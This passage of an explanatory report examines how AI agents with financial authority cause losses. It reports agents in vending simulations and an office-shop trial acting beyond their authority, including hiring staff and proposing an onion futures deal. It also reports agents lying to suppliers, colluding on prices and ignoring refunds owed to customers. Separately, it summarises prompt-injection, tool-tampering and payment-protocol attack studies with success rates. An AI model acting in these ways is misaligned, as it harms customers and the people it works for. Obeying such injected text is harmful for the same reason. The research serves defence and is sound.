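If the agents of 1,000 customers make the same mistake in one week, the grocer has to take back 495,000 apples and the banks face up to 1,000 disputes. The association warns that banks built their dispute systems for purchases made by people and may not have the staff to handle so many disputes.

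### From failure to consequence

Gong's risk table separates cause from damage more cleanly. Each of its seven rows lists a failure, its financial consequence and a control in separate columns. For example, if an agent exceeds its mandate, the consequence is an unauthorised payment, trade or purchase, and the controls include narrower permissions and referral to a person. If the agent's key for signing payments leaks, the consequence is a loss of assets, and the controls include wallet recovery and simulating each transaction before it goes through.

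Gong deliberately lists payment and settlement separately from the wallet. An agent with valid permission and a secure wallet can still pay the wrong recipient, or pay for a service that never arrives. The listed consequences are unrecoverable transfers, accounts that don't match, cash shortages and settlement delays. The controls include delivery receipts and reconciliation records, which would help a firm find and prove the mistake but wouldn't reverse a stablecoin payment.

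The "reputation" row covers the ratings that agents use to choose each other, which a dishonest seller can inflate with fake feedback so that buyers trust it too much. The table has no row for a company losing its customers' trust. The columns also partly overlap. A "hidden policy breach" is listed as a financial consequence, but a breach can cost nothing until a regulator finds it or it leads to a bad trade. The table gives no amounts or frequencies, so it can help a firm decide what to look for but not how much money to set aside.

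Gong also describes damage much larger than the payment that led to it. An agent might pay a small amount for a dataset that supports a major investment decision. If a payment agent hires another agent to check recipients for money laundering, and the second agent misses a launderer, the firm may face legal trouble. A spending cap of a few dollars would allow both purchases without limiting either loss.

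### Who bears the damage first, and when it shows

The party that first bears a loss often passes it on through a refund, a dispute or a lawsuit. None of the lists gives timings, so those below are rough estimates based on how payments, deliveries and disputes usually work.

| Kind of damage | Who bears it first | Can it be reversed? | How soon it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money sent to a thief or the wrong recipient | Principal | Often on a card; on stablecoins only if the recipient agrees | Minutes with alerts, otherwise at the next account check |
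| Wrong item or quantity | Principal | Usually, if the seller accepts returns | On delivery |
| Higher prices because the agent favours certain sellers | Principal | Rarely, because few customers notice | Perhaps never |
| Too little insurance or a lower credit score | Principal | Not for a past accident; a score can recover | At the next claim or loan application |
| Returns and chargebacks | Merchant | Only if the merchant wins the dispute or resells the goods | Days to months |
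| Time spent on complaints and disputes | Bank or merchant | No | As soon as customers call |
| Website traffic from agents | Merchant | No | At once if the site crashes, otherwise with the hosting bill |
| Exposed data | The person the data describes | No, although a bank can replace a card number | Months, or never |
| Fines and lawsuits | The firm or person held responsible | Sometimes, on appeal | Months to years |
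| Loss of trust | The company that customers blame | Slowly | Days for complaints, months for departures |

Late discovery can increase the loss. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's summary of US rules on unauthorised electronic transfers, a customer who reports a transfer within two days of discovering it is liable for at most $50, but there is no cap for a customer who fails to report it within 60 days. This is a good reason to check an agent's payments more often than every two months, although it is unclear whether the caps protect someone who gave an agent access to the account.

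The bankers' catalogue, the OWASP guide and Gong's paper all include disputes, legal trouble, and payments that the principal never approved. Data exposure appears in the bankers' catalogue and throughout the OWASP guide. Gong's table lists a leaked key as a failure but has no separate entry for exposed personal data. The bankers discuss customers' loss of trust at length, and the OWASP guide mentions reputational damage briefly.

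Only the bankers list the cost of returns, customer service and website traffic, or consider customers who end up with too little insurance. Mismatched accounts and cash shortages appear only in Gong's paper. Only the OWASP guide describes an attack that traps an agent in endless self-analysis, which uses up computing power and leaves the agent unable to act.

Agreement between the lists is weak evidence of how often a kind of damage occurs, because an unapproved payment is the first thing anyone would think of when an agent holds a card. A kind of damage also isn't doubtful just because only one list includes it. Bankers think of customer-service costs because they pay them, which security engineers usually don't. Losses from agents that favour certain sellers deserve particular attention because only the bankers' catalogue includes them as a kind of damage, and a count of complaints or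 chargebacks would miss most of them, since customers who don't know they overpaid won't report it.

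## How can an outsider turn an agent's authority into a loss?

A thief normally has to break into a bank account before taking money from it. An agent with financial authority already has access, so an outsider can ignore the password and change what the agent buys, whom it pays or how much. Mao and colleagues group the threats under five headings:

- Agent integrity: an attacker corrupts the agent's reasoning, memory or tools.
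- Transaction authorisation: nothing adequately limits or checks what the agent pays.
- Inter-agent trust: another agent has a false identity, or its owner never intends to deliver.
- Market manipulation: someone uses agents to move prices, or moves prices to exploit agents.
- Regulatory compliance: the agent's payments break financial rules or hide someone else's breach.

Most of the twelve attack paths begin under one heading and end under another. For example, a hidden instruction in an invoice corrupts the agent's reasoning, but the money leaves because no check stops the payment.

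### The four most immediate paths

Mao and colleagues consider four paths the most immediate because in each, a public input, a tool or a piece of software directly triggers a payment that the agent has permission to make. The imaginary firm whose agent pays supplier invoices is vulnerable to all four.

The first, prompt-to-transaction, uses prompt injection to make the model request a payment to the attacker's account. The request passes the payment tool's format and limit checks, so the tool sends the money. To the bank, the payment looks like any other from a customer who logged in correctly.

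Tool-to-reasoning attacks give the agent false information instead of instructions. If a compromised currency service reports the wrong exchange rate, the agent does the arithmetic correctly and overpays. A filter that looks for suspicious commands won't find any, because the input is only a number.

A tool-to-transaction attack changes a transaction after the model has made a sound decision. For example, the model calls a payment tool to send the right supplier $1,800, but the tool has been compromised and replaces the supplier's account number before sending the money. An employee who reads the model's reasoning will see a correct decision, so the fraud shows up only when somebody compares that decision with the payment that left the bank.

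In the supply-to-integrity path, the attacker corrupts a plugin, a code library or a ready-made prompt before the firm installs it. The component can then silently alter payments at every firm that uses it. Mao and colleagues mention a flaw in the launch system of the agent commerce platform Virtuals that could have affected every agent launched the same way. Such losses would hit many firms at once, so insurers couldn't diversify them away.

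Some attacks require more access than others. Anyone can send a firm an invoice, but an attacker can alter a tool or plugin only by compromising or becoming a supplier that the firm trusts.

### Losses that build up slowly

Small price distortions can add up to a large loss. The oracle-to-position path uses an oracle, a service that supplies outside prices to blockchain programs. In an invented example, an agent buys $10,000 of a token every day, and an attacker who sells the token keeps the reported price 0.3% too high. The agent overpays by about $30 a day, or nearly $11,000 a year. If the token's price often moves by several per cent a day, no single trade looks strange, so an alarm on individual payments would probably miss the overpayment.

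Buyers can also lose money gradually through escrow. On Virtuals' platform, a third agent called the evaluator checks the work and decides whether the seller gets the buyer's money. A dishonest seller can bribe the evaluator's owner, secretly run the evaluator, or register many evaluators so that the platform is likely to choose one of them. The buyer then pays for worthless work, and the record shows an approved delivery. Trading without escrow is hardly safer. Mao and colleagues repeat an unaudited claim that agents on the platform had made more than $3 million in transactions with no escrow or verification.

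In the third slow path, an outsider gets an agent to split payments to keep them below reporting thresholds. US money services businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law forbids splitting payments to avoid a report. The outsider can move money this way with less scrutiny, and the agent's principal may have to explain the transfers to investigators. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated attack in which a forged memo about PayPal's limits led an agent to split $57,000 into transfers of less than $10,000. Attempts at payment splitting succeeded only 4.4% of the time on average in the paper's tests.

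The table below lists the remaining five paths. Its last two columns show how many works Mao and colleagues list as direct evidence for each path and whether they call it speculative.

| Path | What the attacker does | Possible loss | Direct evidence | Speculative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-key | Plants text that makes the agent reveal or misuse the key to a wallet | Everything in the wallet | 1 work | No |
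| Agent-to-market | Exploits the model's biases in a negotiation, for example with an extreme opening offer | Worse prices for the principal | 2 works | No |
| Identity-to-market | Creates many false identities to build trust, then uses them together | Bad purchases and distorted prices | 1 work | No |
| Model-to-authorisation | Trains a hidden trigger into the model that defeats the spending check | Payments beyond the agent's limits | 1 work | Yes |
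| Regulation-to-integrity | Uses gaps in the rules to launder money through agents | Investigations, fines and distorted markets | 1 work | Yes |

The "speculative" label doesn't closely match the amount of evidence. Mao and colleagues apply it to the escrow path, which has direct evidence from two works, but not to payment splitting, stolen keys or false identities, which have direct evidence from only one each. Their list of the four immediate paths is better supported, since each path has direct evidence from two or three works.

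Some market attacks don't require access to the agent. In a sandwich attack on a public blockchain, a trader sees an agent's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price, lets the agent pay more, and then sells. An attacker can also publish false news and wait for many agents built on similar models to trade the same way. Spending caps wouldn't prevent the resulting price swing, because each trade may be within its agent's limit.

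### Tests in simulated brokerage accounts

To measure how often attacks on agents succeed, Chen and colleagues built working copies of services such as PayPal, Gmail and the broker Robinhood. In 200 of the finance attacks, the environment was malicious. An honest user asked for an ordinary trade or report, but an attacker had tampered with web pages or with the descriptions of the agent's tools. In another 200, the user was malicious and disguised a harmful request as legitimate work. A firm could face this second kind of attack if it lets customers use its agent or if an attacker gets an employee's password. After each attack, a program checked the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker had achieved the whole goal. The agents also did ordinary financial tasks with no attack.

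The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed. The framework is the software that connects the model to its tools.

| Framework | Model | Malicious environment | Malicious user | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6% | 4.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | 5.5% | 94.9% |
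| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | 22.0% | 95.1% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 30.5% | 96.6% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 51.5% | 97.7% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 33.6% | 37.8% | 12.8% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 92.9% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 96.5% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 18.5% | 96.7% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 26.2% | 26.0% | 92.8% |
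| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.8% | 68.0% | 92.4% |

A firm couldn't identify the safer agents by testing them on ordinary tasks. Ten of the eleven combinations of model and framework completed more than 92% of those tasks, but their failure rates under attack from the environment ranged from 0.6% to 60%. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, failed most ordinary tasks but still carried out a third of the attacks, probably because one bad trade takes fewer steps than a portfolio review. The framework also matters for some models. Moving GPT-5.2 from OpenAI's framework to OpenClaw halved its failures when the user was malicious, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about equally well in both frameworks it was tested in.

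Attacks from the environment worked best when they changed one detail of a task the user had requested. Across nine of the combinations, the agents bought or sold an inflated quantity in 40.7% of the relevant attacks and reversed a trade, for example by selling instead of buying, in 38.5%. They sold the whole portfolio and sent the money away in only 3.2%. Averaging the published rates gives about 24% for attacks that redirected a genuine payment to the attacker. The most damaging attack therefore succeeded least often, which is reassuring about large losses but less so about small ones that look like normal business.

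The attacker's route mattered even more. With GPT models in OpenAI's framework, tampering only with the environment, such as web pages and news, worked 1–4% of the time, while tampering with a tool's description, the text that tells the model how to use the tool, worked 47–55% of the time. The headline rates therefore greatly overstate the danger to these agents from someone who controls only a website, and understate the danger from a dishonest tool supplier. Claude Opus 4.6 never followed a false tool description in the finance tests.

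For some models, the success rates also leave out part of the harm. GPT-5.2 resisted 97 of the 200 attacks by malicious users, but in 25.8% of those 97 cases it took harmful actions before it stopped, an average of 3.6. Adding these roughly 25 cases to the 103 successful attacks raises the share of tests in which it did something harmful from 51.5% to about 64%. The same calculation raises GPT-5.4's share from 30.5% to about 57%. The Claude models rarely took harmful actions before stopping in the attacks they resisted. Chen and colleagues call all these actions irreversible, but the actions include emails and invoices as well as trades, and an unpaid invoice costs nobody money.

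The lead author and several co-authors work at Virtue AI, which sells AI security, so they benefit if firms worry about attacks. But they have released the platform as open source, so others can check the results.

Many earlier studies tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024 and that includes banking tasks. Its tools are simple simulations, and the attacker's instruction is usually added to the end of a tool's output. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but they are promoting a rival benchmark. Mao and colleagues, who have no rival benchmark to promote, object that AgentDojo omits attacks specific to finance. Doing well on its banking tasks shows that an agent can ignore a blunt instruction to send money, but provides little evidence of how the agent would handle a false price or a payment tool that changes the recipient.

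### Attacks on a payment protocol

Payment protocols are supposed to make an agent's purchases verifiable. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the parties sign a chain of mandates, which are checkable records of what the customer has allowed. The first version had separate mandates for the customer's request, the cart and the payment. If a merchant changes the cart after it is signed, the chain breaks and the payment fails. But the signatures can't show that the agent put the right product in the cart.

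In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested attacks on a shopping agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes ten times in each condition. With honest listings, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. When they hid an instruction in a product description, it ranked that product first all ten times, and six of those rankings clearly contradicted the shopper's preferences. In a separate attack, a dishonest user tried ten times to get other customers' data and succeeded twice.

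These samples are very small. For two successes in ten, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 51%. The first attack also counted as a success once the product topped the list, although the shopper still had to choose it and approve the cart and the payment.

A larger study makes the merchant the attacker in every case. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents specify by default, and tested three attacks:

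- The merchant's text makes the agent look up another customer's payment methods. This worked 90% of the time.
- The agent builds a cart that differs from what the customer saw, for example with an inflated price or an item nobody asked for. This worked 56% of the time.
- One factual claim, about stock or about how one product relates to another, moves the agent from a cheaper item to a more expensive one. This worked 73.3% of the time.

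The last attack is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction. Developers can train a model to ignore commands in web pages, but a shopping agent has to consider facts about products. The cart matches the listing, the price is correct and every signature is valid. Louck and colleagues found that the attack worked to some extent on all seventeen Google models they tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. It succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so the weakness isn't inevitable. The attack is also hard to distinguish from advertising, since a salesperson may truthfully call a cheaper shoe last year's model.

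Google's security document for AP2 calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates, such as a price range, to contain the damage. Louck and colleagues point out that the sample agent for purchases that a customer confirms in person leaves those limits empty. Payment methods are also looked up before any mandate exists, so those limits cannot apply to the lookup. Louck and colleagues have designed their own defence for AP2, which gives them some reason to emphasize its gaps, but anyone can inspect the sample code.

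The version of AP2 that Google released in April 2026 lets a customer sign a set of limits and leave. The agent then signs the final order with its own key. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to this version and rated eight of them high severity in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built a test system and demonstrated five attacks that together cover all eight. Manipulated catalogue data or messages reach the agent before it signs, and it validly signs an order that the customer didn't intend. As in the other two studies, the attacker doesn't forge anything. The demonstrations prove that the attacks are possible, but neither they nor the severity ratings show how often such attacks happen in practice.

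### From a successful attack to a settled loss

These success rates don't measure the probability of losing money. The simulated accounts have no bank that might hold a suspicious transfer and no owner who might notice and report it. Some successful attacks wouldn't directly cost the victim anything. In the attack on AP2 that succeeded 90% of the time, the merchant's text brings up labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", which expose another customer's data but can't be used on their own to make a payment.

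The reported size of a loss can also be misleading. In one of the simulations by Chen and colleagues, a user asked for 200 shares at $167.60, a total of $33,520. False notices of a trading halt led the agent to buy 200 shares of a different company at $6.33, for $1,266. Chen and colleagues report a loss of about $32,254, which is the difference between the two totals. But that money stayed in the user's account, and the user also owned $1,266 worth of shares, which could probably be sold for about the same amount. The actual loss would be any fall in the price of those shares before the sale, plus trading costs and any rise in the price of the shares the user had wanted.

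The way the attacks were chosen raised the success rates in one respect and lowered them in another. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker refine each attempt up to ten times against GPT-5.1, then used the successful attacks unchanged on every other model. Keeping only the successes made the rates higher than a random hostile email would achieve. But a determined thief would refine the attack against the agent he wanted to rob. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.6% rate comes from attacks tuned on another company's model, and it could rise if someone tuned them on Claude. Attacks from the environment worked better on Gemini 3 Pro than on any of the GPT models, so similarity to GPT-5.1 doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

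Results also go out of date as developers release new models, but a newer model isn't always safer. In OpenClaw, attacks from the environment succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 26.2% of cases, against GPT-5.4 in 34.9% and against GPT-5.5 in 15.5%. In the AP2 studies, attacks succeeded most often against small, inexpensive Google models, which a shop might well choose for millions of routine purchases.

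A rough calculation shows how much the later steps affect the loss. Suppose 1,000 shopping agents read a hostile page that tries to make each one send $200 to a thief. At a 4% success rate, the top of the range for environment-only attacks on the GPT models, 40 agents send a total of $8,000. If banks and customers stop half the payments and card disputes recover 80% of the rest (both invented figures), the customers lose $800. If the payments that get through are in stablecoins, which card disputes can't recover, the customers lose $4,000.

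Suppose a merchant uses one factual claim to sell the same 1,000 customers a product that costs $15 more and is no better. At the 73.3% rate for Flash-Lite, 733 of them overpay by a total of $10,995. The bank has no reason to stop a correctly signed purchase from a real shop. If one in ten of those 733 notices and returns the product, the rest still lose about $9,900, more than twelve times what the card customers lost to the thief.

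## How do agents lose money when nobody attacks them?

The merchant who sold 1,000 customers a more expensive product only had to nudge their agents towards a slightly worse choice. Agents also make bad choices without a nudge. An agent may make a poor decision where its instructions leave a gap, or take a step that helps with the task but that nobody authorized. It may work competently, but for its developer or a paying shop instead of the customer. It may also do something that would be harmless on its own but causes harm because thousands of other agents do it at the same time.

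### Gaps in the instructions

In December 2025, an agent bought an Anthropic employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Nobody had deceived the agent. Claude had interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, and the agent could not check with the employee before closing the deal. It judged his taste correctly but did not know he already had that snowboard, which he could hardly have overlooked if he had been shopping for himself.

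The snowboard changed hands in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents represented both buyers and sellers. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let their agents post listings, haggle and close deals on Slack for a week. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the version of the market whose deals people actually carried out.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel to compare two models. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller than a Haiku agent, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price. One broken folding bike went to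 the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

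The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so prices among strangers might differ more. Anthropic earns more from its stronger models, so it benefits from this result. But it assigned the models at random and compared the same items, which makes the price gap fairly convincing. Both models belonged to the same generation, so the experiment shows that bigger models have an advantage over smaller ones but doesn't test whether newer models bargain better than older ones.

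Instructions rarely specify how many offers the agent should look at. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft Research built a simulated market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants and home repairs, and businesses' agents replied with proposals. All the models they tested, including GPT-5, strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering something better, so a customer who asks such an agent for a good plumber may get the one whose agent replied first. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the search had already found the right businesses, but did worse as the market grew.

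*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar bias. The researchers built a mock online shop and shuffled the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected an agent's choice. The models generally preferred cheaper and better-rated products, but the strength of the preference varied a lot. All of them favoured the top row of the page, but different models favoured different columns, so switching models may replace one arbitrary bias with another. If two equally rated kettles cost $30 and $34 and the $34 one is in the favoured position, the customer may pay $4 more just because of where it appears on the page.

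### Agents that run a shop

Unlike a shopping agent that makes a single choice, an agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its earlier mistakes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack. Staff from the evaluation company Andon Labs restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

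The agent lost money. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when the agent bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink available online for $15, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It passed up as much as $85 in profit, which would not appear in an account of its losses.

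Employees also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. Even if they did it for fun, this is closer to the manipulation described in the previous section. So is a later trial in the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters set out to test the agent. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

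Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the office shop did better in its second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the original model, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic made many other changes at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts these procedures among the most effective changes.

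A second agent, introduced as the shop's chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both give up an item's full price, while a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite this supervisor, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

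A person always had to confirm the agent's purchases because Anthropic never gave it access to a payment interface. The sums were also small. By August 2025, Andon Labs' whole network of real vending machines had seven machines and a little over $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A network of that size can reveal unforeseen kinds of mistakes, but it is far too small to show how often an agent makes them.

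In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), models repeatedly ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. The agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant messages from which they rarely recovered. The failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory probably wouldn't have prevented them.

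Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which each model starts with $500 and runs the machine for one simulated year. The machine's location costs $2 a day, so an agent that sells nothing runs out of money after 250 days. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. The table combines the leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each an average of five or six runs.

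| Model family | Average final balance, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.6: $8,018; 4.7: $10,937; 5: $11,182; 5.5: $9,235 |
| GPT | 5.5: $7,524; 5.6 Sol: $9,619; 6 Astra: $15,515; 6 Sol: $14,428 |
| Grok | 4.3: $35; 4.5: $3,887; 4.6: $9,047; 4.7: $10,537 |

Newer models mostly earn more, and the Grok models went from losing nearly all their starting money to multiplying it by 21 within a few versions. Opus 5.5 is an exception, but I wouldn't read much into it, because its average is $1,947 below that of Opus 5, and Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, though that figure doesn't come from a person playing the game. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made about a quarter of that.

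Some agents lost money because they trusted others too much. Futurism reported that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to have closed. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 and energy drinks at $6, so the vending machine could hardly make a profit on them.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the opposite problem and came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. It recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it missed wholesale discounts because it placed only small orders. Its suspicions were partly right, since the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. But they make the score hard to interpret, because an agent that thinks its suppliers are fictional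 may well behave differently with real ones.

### Steps that nobody allowed

When an employee reported thefts from the office shop's fridge, the agent tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The plan served the shop's interests in a way, but the agent had no authority to hire anyone. It dropped the plan only when another employee objected.

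An onion contract came closer to creating a real liability. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price in advance for onions to be bought in January. The agent acting as chief executive proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with the two sides settling the difference once the January price was known. If onions had then cost 80 cents, the shop would have owed 400 × $0.15 = $60. A $100 spending cap would have allowed that payment. But a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and a lawyer's first letter about a breach would probably cost more than $60. Neither agent flagged a problem, and they cancelled the deal only after an employee told them about the law.

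In both cases, the agents had a clear goal but only a vague idea of its limits. A human shopkeeper usually understands that running a fridge doesn't include hiring guards or writing derivatives contracts, so the employer doesn't have to say so. The problem is probably worse when the instructions emphasise a single number. Andon Labs tells agents in its simulation that they will be "judged solely on" their bank account balance, which gives them a reason to treat as permitted anything that isn't explicitly forbidden.

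In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the test where several agents run competing vending machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 started a wholesale business and planned to install a second machine, although its task covered only one, Inc. Russia reported. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda but told another it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the false price.

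Such steps raise the agent's balance at first. The real losses would come later, if suppliers noticed and refused further business or sued, but the balance at the end of the simulated year doesn't include them. A firm that judged its agent by the account balance would also miss these losses.

Newer models aren't reliably more restrained. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers. OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Andon Labs never saw GPT-6 Astra lie, but it did catch GPT-6 Sol lying. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up, which excludes ordinary errors.

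Inc. Russia also reported the researchers' reservations that the models knew they were in a simulation and that the benchmark offers individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by reliability. Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argued that the models' awareness of the simulation was no reason to dismiss the results, since people can normally tell a game from real life and nobody has shown that current models can.

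### Whose interests does the agent serve?

An agent can follow its instructions well and still cost the customer money if its maker earns something from the choice. The bankers' catalogue includes referral fees among its worries, and a simple formula shows how they would work. Suppose the agent recommends the offer with the highest score:

> score = value to the customer − price + w × commission

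The weight w is how much the agent counts the developer's income when it makes decisions. At w = 0 the agent works only for the customer, and at w = 1 it counts a dollar for the developer as much as a dollar for the customer.

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones. One charges $140 and pays no commission, and the other charges $149 and pays the agent's developer $12. If the agent gives the commission no weight (w = 0), it picks the cheaper shop. If it weighs a dollar of commission the same as a dollar of price (w = 1), the commission outweighs the $9 price difference, so it picks the more expensive shop. The customer then loses $9 and the developer gains $12. The agent switches to the more expensive shop once w exceeds 9/12, or 0.75.

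The formula also limits the damage. When the products are equally good, the agent picks the more expensive shop only if the difference in price is at most w times the difference in commission. If w is 1 and commissions are at most 5% of the price, a biased agent can cost its customer at most about 5% per purchase. That is small enough for most people to miss, as the employees in Project Deal missed a disadvantage of about $2.50 in a market where the median price was $12. If a developer sets w above 1, the limit rises, and the main check on the developer is the risk that customers notice.

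Current models don't seem to favour merchants who pay for promotion by default. Allouah and colleagues found that agents in their mock shop were less likely to pick products marked as sponsored. But the agents could avoid these products only because the page labelled them, and a commission paid privately to the developer would carry no label. The agents also preferred products endorsed by the shopping platform, which may earn money from the sale. A developer could change any of these preferences through training, or with one line of instructions that the customer never sees. Neither this experiment nor Project Deal included a hidden commission, so they don't show how much customers would lose to one.

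The vending simulations show how an agent loyal to its owner can treat customers. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Inc. Russia added that the model never lied directly to customers but deliberately ignored requests from people who were owed a refund. These customers knew, or could have guessed, that the machine worked for its owner, whereas someone whose own shopping assistant secretly works for a shop would have no such warning.

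### Many agents making the same trade

A household or firm can limit what its own agent loses by setting a spending cap, but it can't control what happens when other agents act at the same time. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 agents may each trade up to $5,000 of one company's shares a day, and the price moves by 1% for every $5 million of net buying or selling. A single agent's $5,000 trade then moves the price by 0.001%, which nobody would notice.

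If each agent decides independently whether to buy or sell, most of the trades cancel out. If their decisions are correlated, fewer do. For n agents that each trade an amount x, with a correlation of ρ between any two agents' decisions, the typical size of the net order (its standard deviation) is

> x × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation between two agents | Typical net order | Price move |
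|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $500,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | about $5 million | about 1% |
| 1 (identical) | $50 million | 10% |

The middle row is the worrying one because a correlation of 0.01 makes the typical price move ten times as large, yet it is too weak for someone watching any two of the agents to see a connection. Agents could easily reach that level if they run on the same model, read the same news and have similar instructions. Thousands of copies of a model would share the kind of habits that Allouah and colleagues measured, such as favouring products in the top row.

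In the last row, every agent stays within its $5,000 limit, but the price still falls by 10% if they all sell. The first agents to sell get nearly the full price and the last get 10% less, so on average the sellers lose about 5%, or $250 each. People who own the share but don't use an agent also lose money, but only if they have to sell before the price recovers. A lower limit for every agent would reduce the price drop in proportion. But a principal who lowered the limit alone would give up some freedom to trade and hardly change the price, so each has little reason to go first.

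Agents can also harm a market by agreeing on prices, again without breaking a spending limit. In one Arena game, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all the machines charge at least $2.15 for a bottled drink that cost them $1.50. Once its rivals had agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. To see why undercutting them was profitable, suppose that customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest machine. Three machines that keep the agreement each earn 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day, while one that undercuts the others by a cent earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60.

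Opus 5 matched the new price the next day, so the agreement did customers little harm. In an earlier game, Claude Opus 4.6 went further and organised a price-fixing scheme that raised the price of bottled water to $3. TechRepublic noted that Opus 5 had at one point identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, while its rivals, the GPT model and Kimi, broke two and one respectively. Customers were probably better off with the truces broken than kept.

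Human investors already herd in financial markets. After war broke out in the Middle East in early 2026, some hedge funds with similar positions in UK government bonds sold at about the same time. They reduced their net borrowing against those bonds by 21%, or £19 billion, and the selling amplified the rise in bond yields, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Each fund was prudently cutting its own risk. The market absorbed the selling, but the Committee worries that a larger sell-off could leave too few buyers.

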